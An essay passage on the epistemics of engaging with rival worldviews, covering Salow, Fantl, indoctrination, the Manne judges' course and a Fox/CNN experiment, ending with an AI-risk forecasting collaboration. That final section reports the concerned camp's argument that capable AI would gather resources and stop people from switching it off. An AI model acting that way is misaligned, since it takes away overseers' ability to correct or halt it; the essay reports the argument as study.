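Ahmed and Salow challenge the fourth assumption in *Don't Look Now* with an unmarked clock. Its single hand can point in 60 directions, and a person who glances at it can tell the direction only to within one place. If the hand is at 53, she can rule out everything except 52, 53 and 54. Two of those are even, so she pays 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the number is even, and loses. If the hand is at an even number, she bets on odd and also loses. She knows in advance that she will lose either way, so she would do better not to look.

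It is unclear whether anyone's evidence really works like this. The example requires that she see that the hand is between 52 and 54 without knowing that this is exactly what she has seen. Otherwise, she could infer that the hand is at 53. Dorst's word puzzles depend on a similar uncertainty.

A year in a community is not free, but the assumption that the visitor updates correctly is the hardest to defend. Ahmed and Salow cite the economist John Geanakoplos (1989), whose list of faults that make free information harmful includes taking signals at face value, forgetting and wishful thinking. Immersion encourages all three, since a visitor may take filtered evidence at face value, forget her old objections and want her new friends to be right.

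Suppose the visitor expects to come home with a credence of 0.6 in the diet whatever she finds out about it. She will then adopt the diet regardless, which has an expected value of −£20 by her current credence. Staying at home is worth £0, so she should do that instead.

Smaller errors can do harm too. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, gives the example of someone whose credence in a claim is 0.5. Acting on the claim will gain her £20 if it is true and lose her £30 if it is false, so she should act only if her credence is above 0.6. She then gets mildly favourable news, which should raise her credence to about 0.56. If she overreacts and raises it to 0.625, she will act, at an expected loss of nearly £2. Whitmeyer notes that, for anyone who overreacts, there is some decision in which the loss is as large as you like.

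### Avoiding the wrong books

Some people refuse to engage because they want to protect a belief. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that someone trying to believe in God might read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. Salow (2018) argues in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* that nobody can knowingly bias their own evidence this way.

Salow counts an inquiry as biased towards a claim if a person should expect her evidence to support the claim more strongly afterwards, on average, than it does now. By this definition, a reader doesn't bias her inquiry against evolution just by choosing a creationist book over a biology textbook. She knows the book will list facts that are hard for evolution to explain, and her present credence in evolution should already allow for them. That credence should fall only if the facts are more impressive than she expected, and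 it should rise if the book's best examples are feeble.

The same thing happens with flattery. Someone who hopes she is popular could ask a loyal friend to tell her if she is and to say nothing if she isn't, but then the friend's silence would be evidence that she isn't. Salow accepts that selective reading often produces the belief a person wants. It succeeds because people don't allow for how they selected their evidence, the same mistake that many of Enke's participants made.

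Salow admits that this argument is not conclusive. In its full form, it requires that a person can always tell from her evidence what that evidence is, and the unmarked clock example was designed to cast doubt on that. But the argument seems right for ordinary books, which is awkward for people who refuse to read them. If someone avoids a community's literature because she thinks it contains good evidence, she should already be less confident of her own view. If she thinks it contains none, its evidence is no threat to that view. Apart from the time it would take to read, her only reason to avoid it is that she doesn't trust herself to judge it.

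### If I know it, why listen?

Another argument for refusing needs no such modesty. The philosopher Saul Kripke presented it in a lecture at Cambridge in 1972, though, as Borges recounts, he published it only in 2011, long after Gilbert Harman had made it known. It has become known as the dogmatism paradox:

1. I know that a certain claim is true.
2. Any evidence against it is therefore evidence against something true, so it must be misleading.
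3. I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading.
4. I can therefore disregard any evidence against the claim that I come across in future.

Nearly everyone rejects the conclusion, since it would allow a person who knows something today to ignore any evidence against it that she finds tomorrow. The standard reply, which Harman gave in 1973, is that new evidence can destroy knowledge. In *The Toxin and the Dogmatist*, a man knows that he left a copy of Hume's *Treatise* on his desk, and a colleague then tells him that she borrowed it this morning. He no longer knows that it is on the desk, even if she is joking and it is still there. He therefore can't dismiss what she said on the grounds that he knows where the book is.

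Harman's reply deals with evidence a person has already encountered. Kripke also had in mind someone who decides in advance to avoid such evidence, by not "reading the wrong books" or "associating with the wrong people", as Salow quotes him. He still has his knowledge when he decides, so he can argue that the wrong books could only mislead him.

A person can be sure that any evidence against a claim is misleading only if he is certain of the claim. Suppose he is 95% sure of it, and a book has a 10% chance of containing strong contrary evidence if the claim is true and a 90% chance if it is false. If he finds such evidence, his credence should fall to 0.68, so he should accept before opening the book that finding it would mean about a one in three chance that the claim is false. If he started at 0.999, that chance would be less than 1%. This is why nobody needs to study each new proof that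 1 = 0, but few people are entitled to be that sure about religion or politics.

In *Misleading Evidence and the Dogmatism Puzzle*, Ye instead disputes the third step, arguing that knowing some evidence is misleading doesn't always entitle a person to ignore it. If Ye is right, the argument fails even for people who know their own view is correct.

### Arguments an amateur can't judge

The more plausible defences of refusing to engage appeal to a person's own limitations. The philosopher Neil Levy argues in "Open-Mindedness and the Duty to Gather Evidence" (2006) that people have no duty to examine both sides of a controversy that takes special expertise to judge. He argues that someone without that expertise is more likely to end up further from the truth than closer to it, and would do better to rely on experts. In terms of Good's theorem, she should expect to update badly.

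In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Fantl (2018) argues that a person may still know that an argument's conclusion is false after she has spent a long time on the argument, found every step compelling and failed to find a flaw. People know that things move even if they can't find the flaw in a paradox that seems to prove otherwise, and they know that a magician's rabbit didn't appear from nowhere even if they can't explain the trick. Fantl extends the point to disputes about ethics, politics and religion. He thinks that someone who knows an argument is misleading usually shouldn't engage with it open-mindedly, which he defines as being willing to lose confidence in her belief if she can't find a flaw.

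Fantl says that an argument that seems flawless is weakest as evidence when the person judging it could easily be fooled. Someone who has never studied statistics can easily find a bad statistical argument flawless. Suppose, with invented figures, that an amateur and an expert would each find a sound argument flawless 90% of the time, but the amateur would find a misleading one flawless 60% of the time and the expert only 10%. Finding the argument flawless then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for the amateur and 9 for the expert. If each began with a credence of 0.10 in the conclusion, the amateur should raise it to about 0.14 and the expert to 0.50.

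On these figures, the amateur should adjust her view a little, whereas Fantl would often let her keep it unchanged. His rule is also hard to follow, because people who are wrong usually think they know too. Fantl allows that a belief's seeming obvious can be a source of knowledge, and his main examples are the beliefs that there is no God and that nobody has psychic powers. But God's existence seems just as obvious to many believers. Two people who each apply the rule sincerely can therefore ignore each other permanently, even though at least one is mistaken.

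Fantl doesn't recommend visiting with one's mind made up either. He argues that in many situations, a person can engage closed-mindedly only by being insincere, disrespectful or ineffective. He makes exceptions for cases such as correcting an easy mistake or standing by people whom a speaker has insulted. Someone who moves in with a religious community, determined that nothing they say will affect her, would probably have to hide this from them for months.

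The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander came to a similar conclusion in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013, later reposted on Slate Star Codex), after finding out how easy he was to fool. When he was young he read *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history, and it seemed obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he couldn't believe he had been taken in. The rebuttals to the rebuttals convinced him again, and this continued for several more rounds.

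Alexander finally stopped being persuaded by Velikovsky when he read other cranks. They were almost as gifted, and each seemed to have proved his theory, but the theories contradicted one another. Noah's flood couldn't be a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit and a meteor strike all at once. Alexander concluded that in ancient history a false argument sounds as convincing to him as a true one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so he should ignore how convincing an argument in that field sounds. If someone now offers him a new theory of the Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense but refuse to change his mind.

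However, he had to read cranks to learn how gullible he was, and if he had read only Velikovsky, he would have become a follower. He also limits the policy to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks most people should apply it far more widely than he does, because a clever talker could persuade them of anything.

Doctors can be cautious about new studies without refusing to engage with the evidence. Alexander had heard someone complain that doctors ignore the latest studies, and then that half or more of all studies are wrong. He points out that the second fact explains the first. Doctors wait for further studies and for institutions to review them, which leaves part of the work of evaluating the evidence to people who are better at it.

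### Mill's objection

John Stuart Mill would have objected to much of this. In *On Liberty* (1859), he says that someone who knows only his own side of a case knows little even of that. Mill thought such a person has to hear the opposing arguments from people who believe them and will defend them as well as they can, not just from his own teachers, who present them along with refutations. Otherwise he never meets the difficulty his own view has to overcome, and he can't tell whether it does.

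Mill's advice to hear a view from people who hold it is surely right for anyone who wants to understand the view. It also helps with filtered evidence, because a teacher who thinks an argument is worthless may leave out whatever makes it attractive. Someone who has refused to listen should therefore be modest about how much she knows about the other side. She may be right to reject a doctrine because the experts do, but she is in no position to explain what its followers think or why.

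Mill is less convincing about amateurs, because his advice works best for people who can tell good arguments from bad ones. Levy and Alexander fear earnest believers with a lifetime of practice, because such people may be equally persuasive whether or not they are right.

But the amateur who defers to experts still depends on someone having followed the argument. Fantl summarises a case for engagement, which he traces partly to Mill, that letting people express unpopular views does no good unless somebody listens. If no historian had examined a theory like Velikovsky's, historians' agreement would be poor evidence against it. Mill's argument therefore supports a duty to engage for a profession or a society more clearly than for each of its members. Alexander accepts something close to this. He thinks people who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths,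 but he is glad that some people are like this, since only they can discover that something basic is wrong.

Philosophers disagree about whether refusing to engage with a rival worldview can be an error of reasoning. Many hold that epistemic norms, the rules for believing well, apply only to how people respond to evidence they already have. On that view, deciding not to read a book can be imprudent or immoral, but it isn't irrational in the way that reading it and ignoring its contents would be. *Epistemic Norms on Evidence-Gathering* argues against this, partly because people criticise one another for gathering evidence badly. A detective who interviews only the witnesses he likes has gone wrong even if he reasons correctly from what they tell him.

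### Staying at home is immersion too

All the defences of refusal assume that staying within one's own worldview is safe. But the people who share that worldview also filter arguments, and someone who stays among them would lose something by disagreeing with them. Mill saw this too when he remarked that the causes which make a man a churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. Alexander notes in passing that the claim that astrology doesn't work can sound weird to someone who grew up in the right circles.

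Suppose a woman raised in the community has a credence of 0.90 in its central claim. She thinks a year in the visitor's city would lower it to 0.40, mainly because she would like the people and skip her prayers. If the visitor, whose credence is 0.10, should stay home because she expects her beliefs to drift, so should this woman. Under that rule, both keep the beliefs they were raised with, even though one of them must be badly wrong.

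The outsider therefore needs a reason to trust her own community over the rival one, and it can't just be that her own community's beliefs seem true to her. Expertise sometimes provides one. For example, astronomers predict eclipses to the minute, and anyone can check their predictions, whatever her own beliefs about the stars. Alexander has a weaker reason to trust professors of archaeology over people who think that Venus was a comet. He can't judge the arguments himself, but he has found that the professors' rivals contradict one another. A consensus deserves more trust if its members can gain by exposing each other's mistakes than if doing so would lose them their friends.

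On questions about God or how to live, the two sides usually disagree about who the experts are. Becoming an expert herself helps the visitor less than one might expect, because she may have to learn from the community. Fantl says that a writer who presents her opponents' case well also trains readers to judge her own argument, which makes it harder for them to dismiss it on the grounds that they are amateurs. A year of immersion can train the visitor in a similar way, but the people who train her will also have taught her which objections to take seriously.

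The two choices can have different stakes even when the two environments are equally unreliable. Suppose the outsider thinks that a visit carries a 4% chance of a mistaken conversion, and that one would cost her £50,000 in lost earnings. The visit then has to be worth at least £2,000 to her in other ways. This expected loss is a good reason not to go, but it isn't evidence that the community is wrong, so her credence should stay where it was.

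High stakes can also be a reason to listen, for example if the community claims to have seen a danger that everyone else has missed. But anyone can claim that the stakes are enormous. In the puzzle called Pascal's Mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of getting it seems worth the money. Alexander says he has never heard a coherent refutation of this argument, nor met anyone who lives by it. Before she lets the size of a threat decide whether she listens, the outsider needs some evidence that distinguishes this warning from the many others she could have heard.

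The more extreme kinds of immersion are harder to reverse than refusal, which is a reason for caution about them. Someone who declines an invitation this year can usually accept it next year, but if she gives away her savings, she can't get them back. New standards of evidence may be just as hard to undo, since she will no longer see any reason to undo them. Refusal isn't perfectly reversible either, because another year at home will make the rival view seem stranger, and if the view includes a warning, the deadline for acting on it may pass. Reading a book commits her to very little either way, so it needs much less justification than moving in with the view's adherents.

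### Listening without making up one's mind

People who worry about being persuaded often overlook that they can hear the arguments now and decide what to believe later. Salow's example of a good listener is a juror who has just heard the prosecution. The case sounds strong, but no stronger than she should have expected, so she keeps an open mind until she has heard the defence. If the defence is weaker than she expected, she can reasonably conclude that the defendant is guilty.

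There is some mathematical support for this. Whitmeyer reports a result by other economists that someone who underreacts to evidence, so that her credence ends up between where it started and where Bayes' rule would put it, is never worse off on average than if she had heard nothing, though she may miss opportunities. So a visitor who can't respond perfectly is safer moving too little than too much. If she moves too little, she also does at least as well on average as someone who refuses to listen, as long as listening takes no time or effort.

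Underreacting can still do harm. In another of Whitmeyer's examples, a woman starts with a probability of 0.5 and always updates only half as far as she should. She faces the same choice as before, in which acting gains her £20 or loses her £30. Her expected gain is £5 with a brief report but only £4.58 with a more detailed one, because the detailed report sometimes contains moderately good news that she is too cautious to act on. A perfect Bayesian would expect £5 from either. Being cautious is therefore better than refusing to listen, but a cautious person can't assume that more evidence will always help her.

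The result also applies only to someone who changes her beliefs too little in response to everything. It doesn't cover a visitor who gives her hosts' arguments half the weight they deserve but grows fonder of their doctrine at every dinner, because she is overreacting to the dinners.

People also can't postpone judgement forever. A juror has to reach a verdict, and a visitor who says every year that she needs more time is politely refusing to engage. Alexander is refusing too when he hears out theories of the Bronze Age, agrees that the arguments make sense, and then changes nothing.

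A visitor can postpone actions much more easily than beliefs. She can decide not to join, donate or announce a conversion until she has been home for three months, but on Alston's account belief isn't voluntary. This matters little if she is only reading books or meeting believers for an occasional afternoon. But if she is living in their house, her credence may have changed a lot before the date she set for thinking their views over.

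## How can one tell learning from being recruited?

Once the visitor is home, she has to work out which of her new views she learned and which the community recruited her into. Recruitment means coming to share a group's beliefs mainly through influences that would have worked as well had the beliefs been false. She can't directly observe what would have happened in that case, because she lived through only the actual year. Philosophers of education have long studied a related question, how teaching differs from indoctrination, and some of their answers are more useful to her than others.

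### Indoctrination from the inside

Ranalli (2022), in *Indoctrination*, sorts theories of indoctrination by whether they concern what a teacher teaches, how they teach it, or what effect it has. The simplest theory is that indoctrinating someone means teaching them an ideology, such as Marxism or Christianity. Ranalli objects that lessons on why democracy is just would then count too. Defenders can reply that only false or unjustified ideologies count, but a visitor to a rival worldview would then have to know whether it was false or unjustified before they could use the test, and if they knew that, they wouldn't need it.

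On other theories, which focus on method, teachers indoctrinate when they get students to believe something without letting them evaluate it, for instance by punishing questions. The visitor can check this fairly easily by recalling what happened when she asked questions. However, a community can welcome questions and still indoctrinate. Ranalli quotes Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena (2009), who observe that "the most flagrant indoctrinators will frequently appeal to chains of reasoning". Such indoctrinators teach their students arguments for the doctrine and rebuttals to the heretics.

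In *Indoctrination and Education* (1972), Ivan Snook argued that a teacher indoctrinates by intending students to believe something regardless of the evidence. The visitor can't see her hosts' intentions, and hosts who sincerely think the evidence is on their side could recruit her without that intention.

Harvey Siegel argued in *Educating Reason* (1988) that education should produce people who are moved by reasons. Some theories define indoctrination by the opposite outcome, a dogmatic student who ignores or dismisses relevant challenges. But dogmatism is hard to see in oneself. In the teaching slides *What is to be done?*, Witmer (2023) advises refusing to hold any belief uncritically, but admits that this is easier said than done. Battaly (2018) points out that surroundings can make people closed-minded against their will. After a year immersed in a rival worldview, a person may be willing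 to consider an objection but unable to think of one. Armstrong (2022), in *If this is indoctrination, we are all indoctrinated*, objects that if indoctrination is an inability to assess one's own beliefs critically, nobody escapes it.

Ranalli's own theory, in *Closed-minded Belief and Indoctrination* (2022), is easier to apply. It defines indoctrination as instilling closed-minded belief through "epistemically insulating content", meaning a doctrine that includes a rule against seriously considering the alternatives. The visitor can look for such a rule in her hosts' books and sermons without judging her own state of mind.

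Finding one would be a good reason to suspect the community, but failing to find one wouldn't rule out recruitment. If good dinners raised her credence in the migraine diet from 0.2 to 0.6, the change is unwarranted even if she would gladly listen to a critic. And some dogmatists are right, such as a child who believes that the Earth is round and has never heard what flat-earthers say against it. To find out whether the community recruited her, she has to ask what caused her belief. DiPaolo and Simpson (2016), in *Indoctrination Anxiety and the Etiology of Belief*, argue that a belief's origins can matter directly, not only by drawing attention to something else, such as disagreement.

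### Two weeks of economics for judges

It can be hard to tell what caused a change in belief, even with unusually good data. Between 1976 and 1998, the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges, founded by the legal scholar Henry Manne, gave American judges a two-week course in economics. It paid for them to stay at a beachside hotel and let them bring their families. Much of the money came from companies and pro-business foundations. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended.

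Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, studied what the judges did after the course. Judges who never attended had already differed from those who did, so the researchers compared how each judge's decisions changed after the course with the changes among colleagues who attended in other years. The organisers admitted applicants in the order they applied, and for about a decade there were more applicants than places, so luck partly determined when a judge attended. Courts also assign cases more or less at random, so attendees should have received similar cases to their colleagues.

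| Outcome | Change after the course |
|---|---|
| Economic language in appeal judges' opinions | up about 0.3 of a standard deviation |
| Appeal judges' votes against labour and environmental agencies | up 16 to 17 percentage points |
| Convictions leading to prison, all crimes | up about 6 points |
| Convictions leading to prison, excluding drug crimes | up 8 points |
| Convictions leading to prison, drug crimes only | up 4 points, possibly by chance |

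In some versions of the analysis, judges' votes on the agencies had begun to change in the three years before they attended the course, so some may have enrolled because their views were already shifting. The result for those votes also disappears when courts and years with more cases get more weight. Still, the judges seem to have ruled differently afterward.

They may have learned some economics. The course stayed within the mainstream of the discipline, and the lecturers included Paul Samuelson as well as Milton Friedman. The Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who attended, praised the course for "lifting the veil on such mysteries as regression analyses".

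A judge who had never considered what a regulation costs might well find more regulations unreasonable after learning to consider it. Ash and colleagues also cite a 2011 study by Baye and Wright, which found that parties were less likely to appeal attendees' antitrust decisions. This suggests the judges had become better at some part of their work.

The case for recruitment is about as strong as the case for learning. George Priest, a regular instructor, recalled that Manne kept the liberal economists to topics where their politics hardly mattered. Samuelson usually lectured on personal investment, while Friedman always began with the legalisation of drugs. To raise money, Manne wrote to eleven large companies about what the course might do for antitrust law, and all of them contributed. After the course, the organisers kept sending the judges material and inviting them to events. Attendees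 appointed by Republican presidents also became more likely to join the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers.

Several suggestive details don't settle whether the judges had learned or been recruited. The course taught little criminal law, so the harsher sentences might mean that judges had absorbed a political outlook along with the economics. Yet a judge who has learned about incentives could easily conclude that heavier penalties deter crime, or that prison is expensive and stops people from working. Sentences for drug crimes changed less, which fits Friedman's opinions, but good students and recruits would both have followed him. The judges' use of statistical language didn't increase, and may have fallen. This is slightly more worrying, because people who learn a discipline's conclusions without its methods can't easily tell when the conclusions are wrong.

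Ash and colleagues suggest that economics persuaded the judges because economists have academic reputations to protect and must report what their analysis shows. If so, the judges were partly right to listen, because a lecturer provides evidence if he would have reported the opposite result had he found it, even if his sponsors chose the topic.

It would help to know how the same judges would have voted after two weeks with equally gifted labour lawyers, and how they responded to later research suggesting that the certainty of punishment may deter crime more than its severity. A judge who had imposed more prison sentences because of what she learned about deterrence should have reconsidered, whereas a recruit might have carried on. Part of the change could still have been in values, since two judges can agree on what a regulation costs and disagree about whether cost should decide the case.

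### Keeping a ledger

The visitor has an advantage over anyone studying judges from their rulings, because she can record her reasons as she goes. Before the visit, she can write down her credence in the community's main claim, say 0.10, and the credence she expects to have when she returns. If the second is higher, then under the Reflection principle she should either raise her credence now or plan to discount the difference.

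With a record like this, people can detect drift that they would miss if they relied on memory. In Lofland and Stark's study, converts later remembered the doctrine as more important to their conversion than it had seemed at the time. There is also some evidence that people can forecast drift, at least in others. The adjudicators in the debating study came close to predicting how far the two sides' beliefs would diverge. Nobody seems to have tested whether visitors who make such forecasts end up with better beliefs.

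The record can fail if her standards change, because she may reread it and decide she was naive when she wrote it. To make such a change easier to notice, she can also write down how strongly she thinks various kinds of evidence would support the claim. If she rates the same kind of evidence much more highly afterwards, she knows her standards have changed, though not which rating is better.

During the visit, she can write down the argument or fact behind each change in her credence and estimate its likelihood ratio. Suppose her credence has risen from 0.10 to 0.40 by the time she returns. Her odds have then increased by a factor of 6, from 1:9 to 2:3. She recorded two independent items, a clinical study that she rated at 2 and a historical argument that she rated at 1.5. Together they account for a factor of 3, which would have raised her credence only to 0.25, so the remaining factor of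 2 came from something else.

It may have come from the dinners, or from something she learned and can't put into words, as an experienced nurse may see that a patient is getting worse before she can say why. She can't tell which from the ledger. The ledger can also balance too easily, because a clever person can find an argument for whatever she already believes. She should therefore enter each item on the day she encounters it, before she knows how much change she has to explain. She can usefully supplement the ledger with Jones's test of self-deception, which is whether a belief survives an honest account of its causes.

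The debating study gives some reason to expect a gap between how much people's beliefs change and how much of that change their arguments can explain, since the arguments that debaters could list seemed to explain little of the shift in their factual beliefs. But the study didn't test whether noticing such a gap helps anyone correct it.

### Critics who don't write back

The visitor should take the largest item in her ledger to the ablest critics she can find. If that item is a study, they may know of a flaw in it or of later studies that her hosts never mentioned. A reminder helped Enke's participants, which suggests that it is worth looking for omitted evidence. But an hour of hearing the other side did not clearly reduce the debaters' bias, and an amateur may find the critics as convincing as she found her hosts.

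Critics may also refuse to talk to her. In *Captives of Controversy*, Scott, Richards and Martin (1990) describe how this happened when each of them tried to study a scientific dispute without taking sides. In Martin's study of the dispute over adding fluoride to drinking water, supporters and opponents answered his letters at similar rates, but only opponents sent him large amounts of material. When he asked for comments on his book manuscript, all three opponents he approached responded, but only four of the twelve supporters did.

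Evelleen Richards studied the chemist Linus Pauling's claim that large doses of vitamin C help cancer patients. Pauling's institute gave her an office and let her search its files for several months. The director of the National Cancer Institute was too busy to see her and arranged for a stand-in, who gave her an hour. Pam Scott studied a plan to import live foot-and-mouth virus into an Australian laboratory. Farmers who opposed the plan circulated her papers and invited her to speak, while its supporters called her work partisan.

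Scott and colleagues argue that treating both sides alike nearly always helps the side with less scientific authority. That side welcomes the researcher while the other becomes suspicious, so the evidence she receives is filtered however fair she tries to be. Richards eventually found herself opposing an official draft report that had left out Pauling's criticisms. Edward Groth, an earlier researcher on fluoridation, avoided being recruited only by leaving the subject.

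These are three people's accounts of their own experiences, mostly about how others used their work rather than about changes in their beliefs. Martin went on drinking fluoridated water. He had also known a prominent critic of fluoridation for years and had spoken publicly about the suppression of such critics, so his even-handed method may not have been the only reason supporters were wary of him. Access also didn't always favour the side that granted it. Richards could examine Pauling's private motives through his letters, but couldn't examine the private motives of Pauling's opponents.

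The visitor can be fair to both sides and still give one much more credence if the evidence strongly favours it. But she needs to hear from both, so she should contact the critics early, before the community starts presenting her as a sympathiser, and note who doesn't reply.

### A friend who stayed and a visit to the other side

Some of her beliefs would have changed even if she had stayed at home. She can look for this by comparing herself with a friend who had similar views and didn't go. Judges who never took the course were also adopting the language of economics, presumably from other sources. When Ash and colleagues included them in the comparison, they no longer found that the course clearly affected language. An attendee who credited the course with all her new vocabulary could therefore have been mistaken.

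One friend is a poor control group, though. She may have stayed at home because she was less curious, or she may change her mind after reading the visitor's letters. Experiments solve the first problem by randomly assigning many people to go or stay, which a single visitor can't do. Even a perfect comparison would show only how much the visit changed the visitor's beliefs, not whether the change was warranted.

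She could learn more about how easily she is swayed by spending an equal period with the other side. If a month with believers triples her odds that the claim is true and a month with their critics cuts them to a third, she may be responding to whoever she is with. This resembles Evans-Pritchard's advice to study a second society, but her second group should disagree with the first about the claim.

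Equal exposure to opposing views doesn't always influence people equally. *Partisan media effects beyond one-shot experimental designs* (2022) randomly assigned people to different news feeds for a week. Democrats whose feed featured opposing outlets became less convinced that Fox News was unfair, but Republicans' opinion of MSNBC didn't improve in the same way. The difference might be due to the outlets or the viewers.

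The order of the visits can also matter, because the first group may have taught her how to judge the second. And if she treats the two influences as cancelling out, she can end up resisting a change of belief that was warranted. If the believers had good evidence and the critics had only charm, she would be wrong to end up where she started. She should compare what influenced her on each visit, as well as how much her credence changed.

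### Staying free to leave

Keeping outside friends and an independent income makes it easier for a person to disagree with a group, though it doesn't show whether she is being recruited. Her friends may also notice changes that she has missed. Galanter's workshop findings provide some support for these safeguards, but they suggest that outside ties protect a person's membership decisions better than her beliefs. No experiment among the studies discussed here has settled this.

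Independence has other limits. Federal judges have their jobs for life, but their rulings still changed after two weeks of lectures. A person can also keep a false belief if she would lose old friends by agreeing with the community.

Delaying commitments gives a weak belief time to fade before she acts on it. Most of the people who joined the Unification Church after the London workshops Barker studied left within two years, so a long delay would have kept many of them from joining. A few days would probably be too short, since the debaters' shift had faded only a little by the second day and some of the change among Gamba and colleagues' students lasted for weeks. Her beliefs can still change during the delay, and a group may reserve some experiences for people who have already committed.

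### When a belief fades after leaving

She can also re-examine her beliefs several months after coming home. A belief that was sustained by the company of believers should weaken without them. An experiment with television viewers shows why the result of this check is hard to interpret.

In 2020 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, to watch its rival CNN. They published the results in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025). The 763 participants had been watching an average of 14 hours of Fox's prime-time programmes a week, according to *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022). The researchers offered about 40% of them, chosen at random, $15 an hour to watch CNN, and this group averaged 5.8 hours a week over four weeks.

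The researchers told Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that they checked compliance by quizzing viewers on the programmes, and that viewers answered 12.4 out of 15 questions correctly on average. They surveyed both groups again three days after the payments ended. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that the CNN group was 6 points more likely to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better than the United States, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. Their rating of Donald Trump fell by about 3 points, but the researchers found no effect on how they voted.

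The CNN group also became more doubtful that Fox would report Trump's mistakes, without coming to think better of CNN. That is some evidence of learning, since people recruited by CNN would probably have grown to like it. However, CNN also filtered its coverage, giving much less attention than Fox to the agreements that Trump's government had helped Israel reach with the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. A viewer could learn true things about the pandemic from CNN and still judge Trump's overall record too harshly.

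Two months later, most of the viewers had gone back to watching Fox and, in Lempinen's account, had returned to their old opinions. Kalla was more cautious. He told Yale Alumni Magazine that the later data were inconclusive, but that many of the effects appeared to have gone.

Suppose a viewer learned in September that infection rates were much higher in the United States than elsewhere, and thought less of Trump's handling of the pandemic as a result. By late November she had returned to her old opinion. Perhaps CNN's tone had been sustaining the new opinion, which faded when she stopped watching. In that case the fading corrected a mistake. Or she may have forgotten the infection rates, in which case it undid a warranted change. Fox may also have given her new reasons to support Trump, or simply resumed its old influence.

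Researchers could try to separate these explanations by asking returning viewers what they remember and then reminding a random half of them of the facts. If the reminder lowered their opinion of Trump again, forgetting would explain at least part of the fading. If they remembered the facts but had gone back to their old opinion, the facts probably weren't what had changed their minds, unless Fox had since given them a good answer to those facts.

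A lasting belief is also ambiguous evidence of learning. The judges continued to vote against regulatory agencies over the longer run, perhaps because they had learned something lasting or because the organisers kept inviting them.

The visitor can run a version of the reminder test with her ledger. Suppose her credence was 0.40 when she came home and has fallen to 0.15 three months later. She writes that figure down and rereads the two items in the ledger, and her credence rises to 0.25, which is what the items originally supported. The simplest explanation is that she had forgotten some of her evidence, and that the rest of her original rise depended on being among believers. The test works only if she recorded the arguments in her own plain words, because her hosts' phrases could bring back the feeling of the visit along with the facts.

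## What happens to people who engage seriously with an AI risk camp?

Researchers have measured a few attempts to change people's minds about the dangers of advanced AI. In the most intensive one, 22 people who disagreed worked through each other's arguments for two months and hardly changed their views. In another, attendees who knew little about the subject were noticeably more worried after a public event that lasted about an hour.

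### What the two camps think

The concerned camp thinks AI has a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe for humanity, and the sceptical camp thinks the chance is very small. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked members of both camps in 2023 for their best arguments.

The concerned members said that AI was improving fast and would probably continue to. They also said that nobody knew how to make sure a very capable system has goals people could live with, a problem known as alignment. They thought a system with almost any goal would find it useful to gather resources and stop people from switching it off, which they call instrumental convergence. They expected competing companies to take too few precautions. They also argued that less intelligent species have often died out after a more intelligent one arrived, as many large mammals did after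 humans reached most continents.

The sceptics replied that many things would have to go wrong in a short time for AI to wipe out humanity by 2100, and that killing everyone is hard because people live in so many different places and conditions. They saw no good reason to expect AI systems to want to harm people, and they gave little weight to long theoretical arguments without examples from real systems. They also thought people would notice early signs of danger and respond.

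The camps agreed on a good deal. The median sceptic gave a 90% probability that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically valuable mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. For a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years, such as AI halving the human population, the sceptics gave 30% and the concerned 40%. They disagreed mainly about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

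A visitor who thinks sceptics regard AI as a toy, or that everyone in the concerned camp is sure of doom, has therefore misunderstood these people. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Most of the concerned participants thought humanity would probably survive the century. Others in their camp are far more pessimistic, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

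### Two months of argument

These answers come from an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran it in April and May 2023. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, reports the results and describes the project as exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration.

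The institute had already tried something similar in 2022 with a larger tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters (generalists with strong records of prediction) discussed threats to humanity for four months. They had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views. Critics suggested that many participants had never properly encountered the case for AI risk, or had been too busy with a dozen other questions to think it through.

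The 2023 project was meant to give the arguments a better chance. Its eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had each put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the earlier tournament. The other eleven participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists, whom the organisers expected to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

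The sceptics read a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. Everyone argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which they tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

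They forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100.

| Camp | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who had made a typing error at the start, but the sceptics' average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

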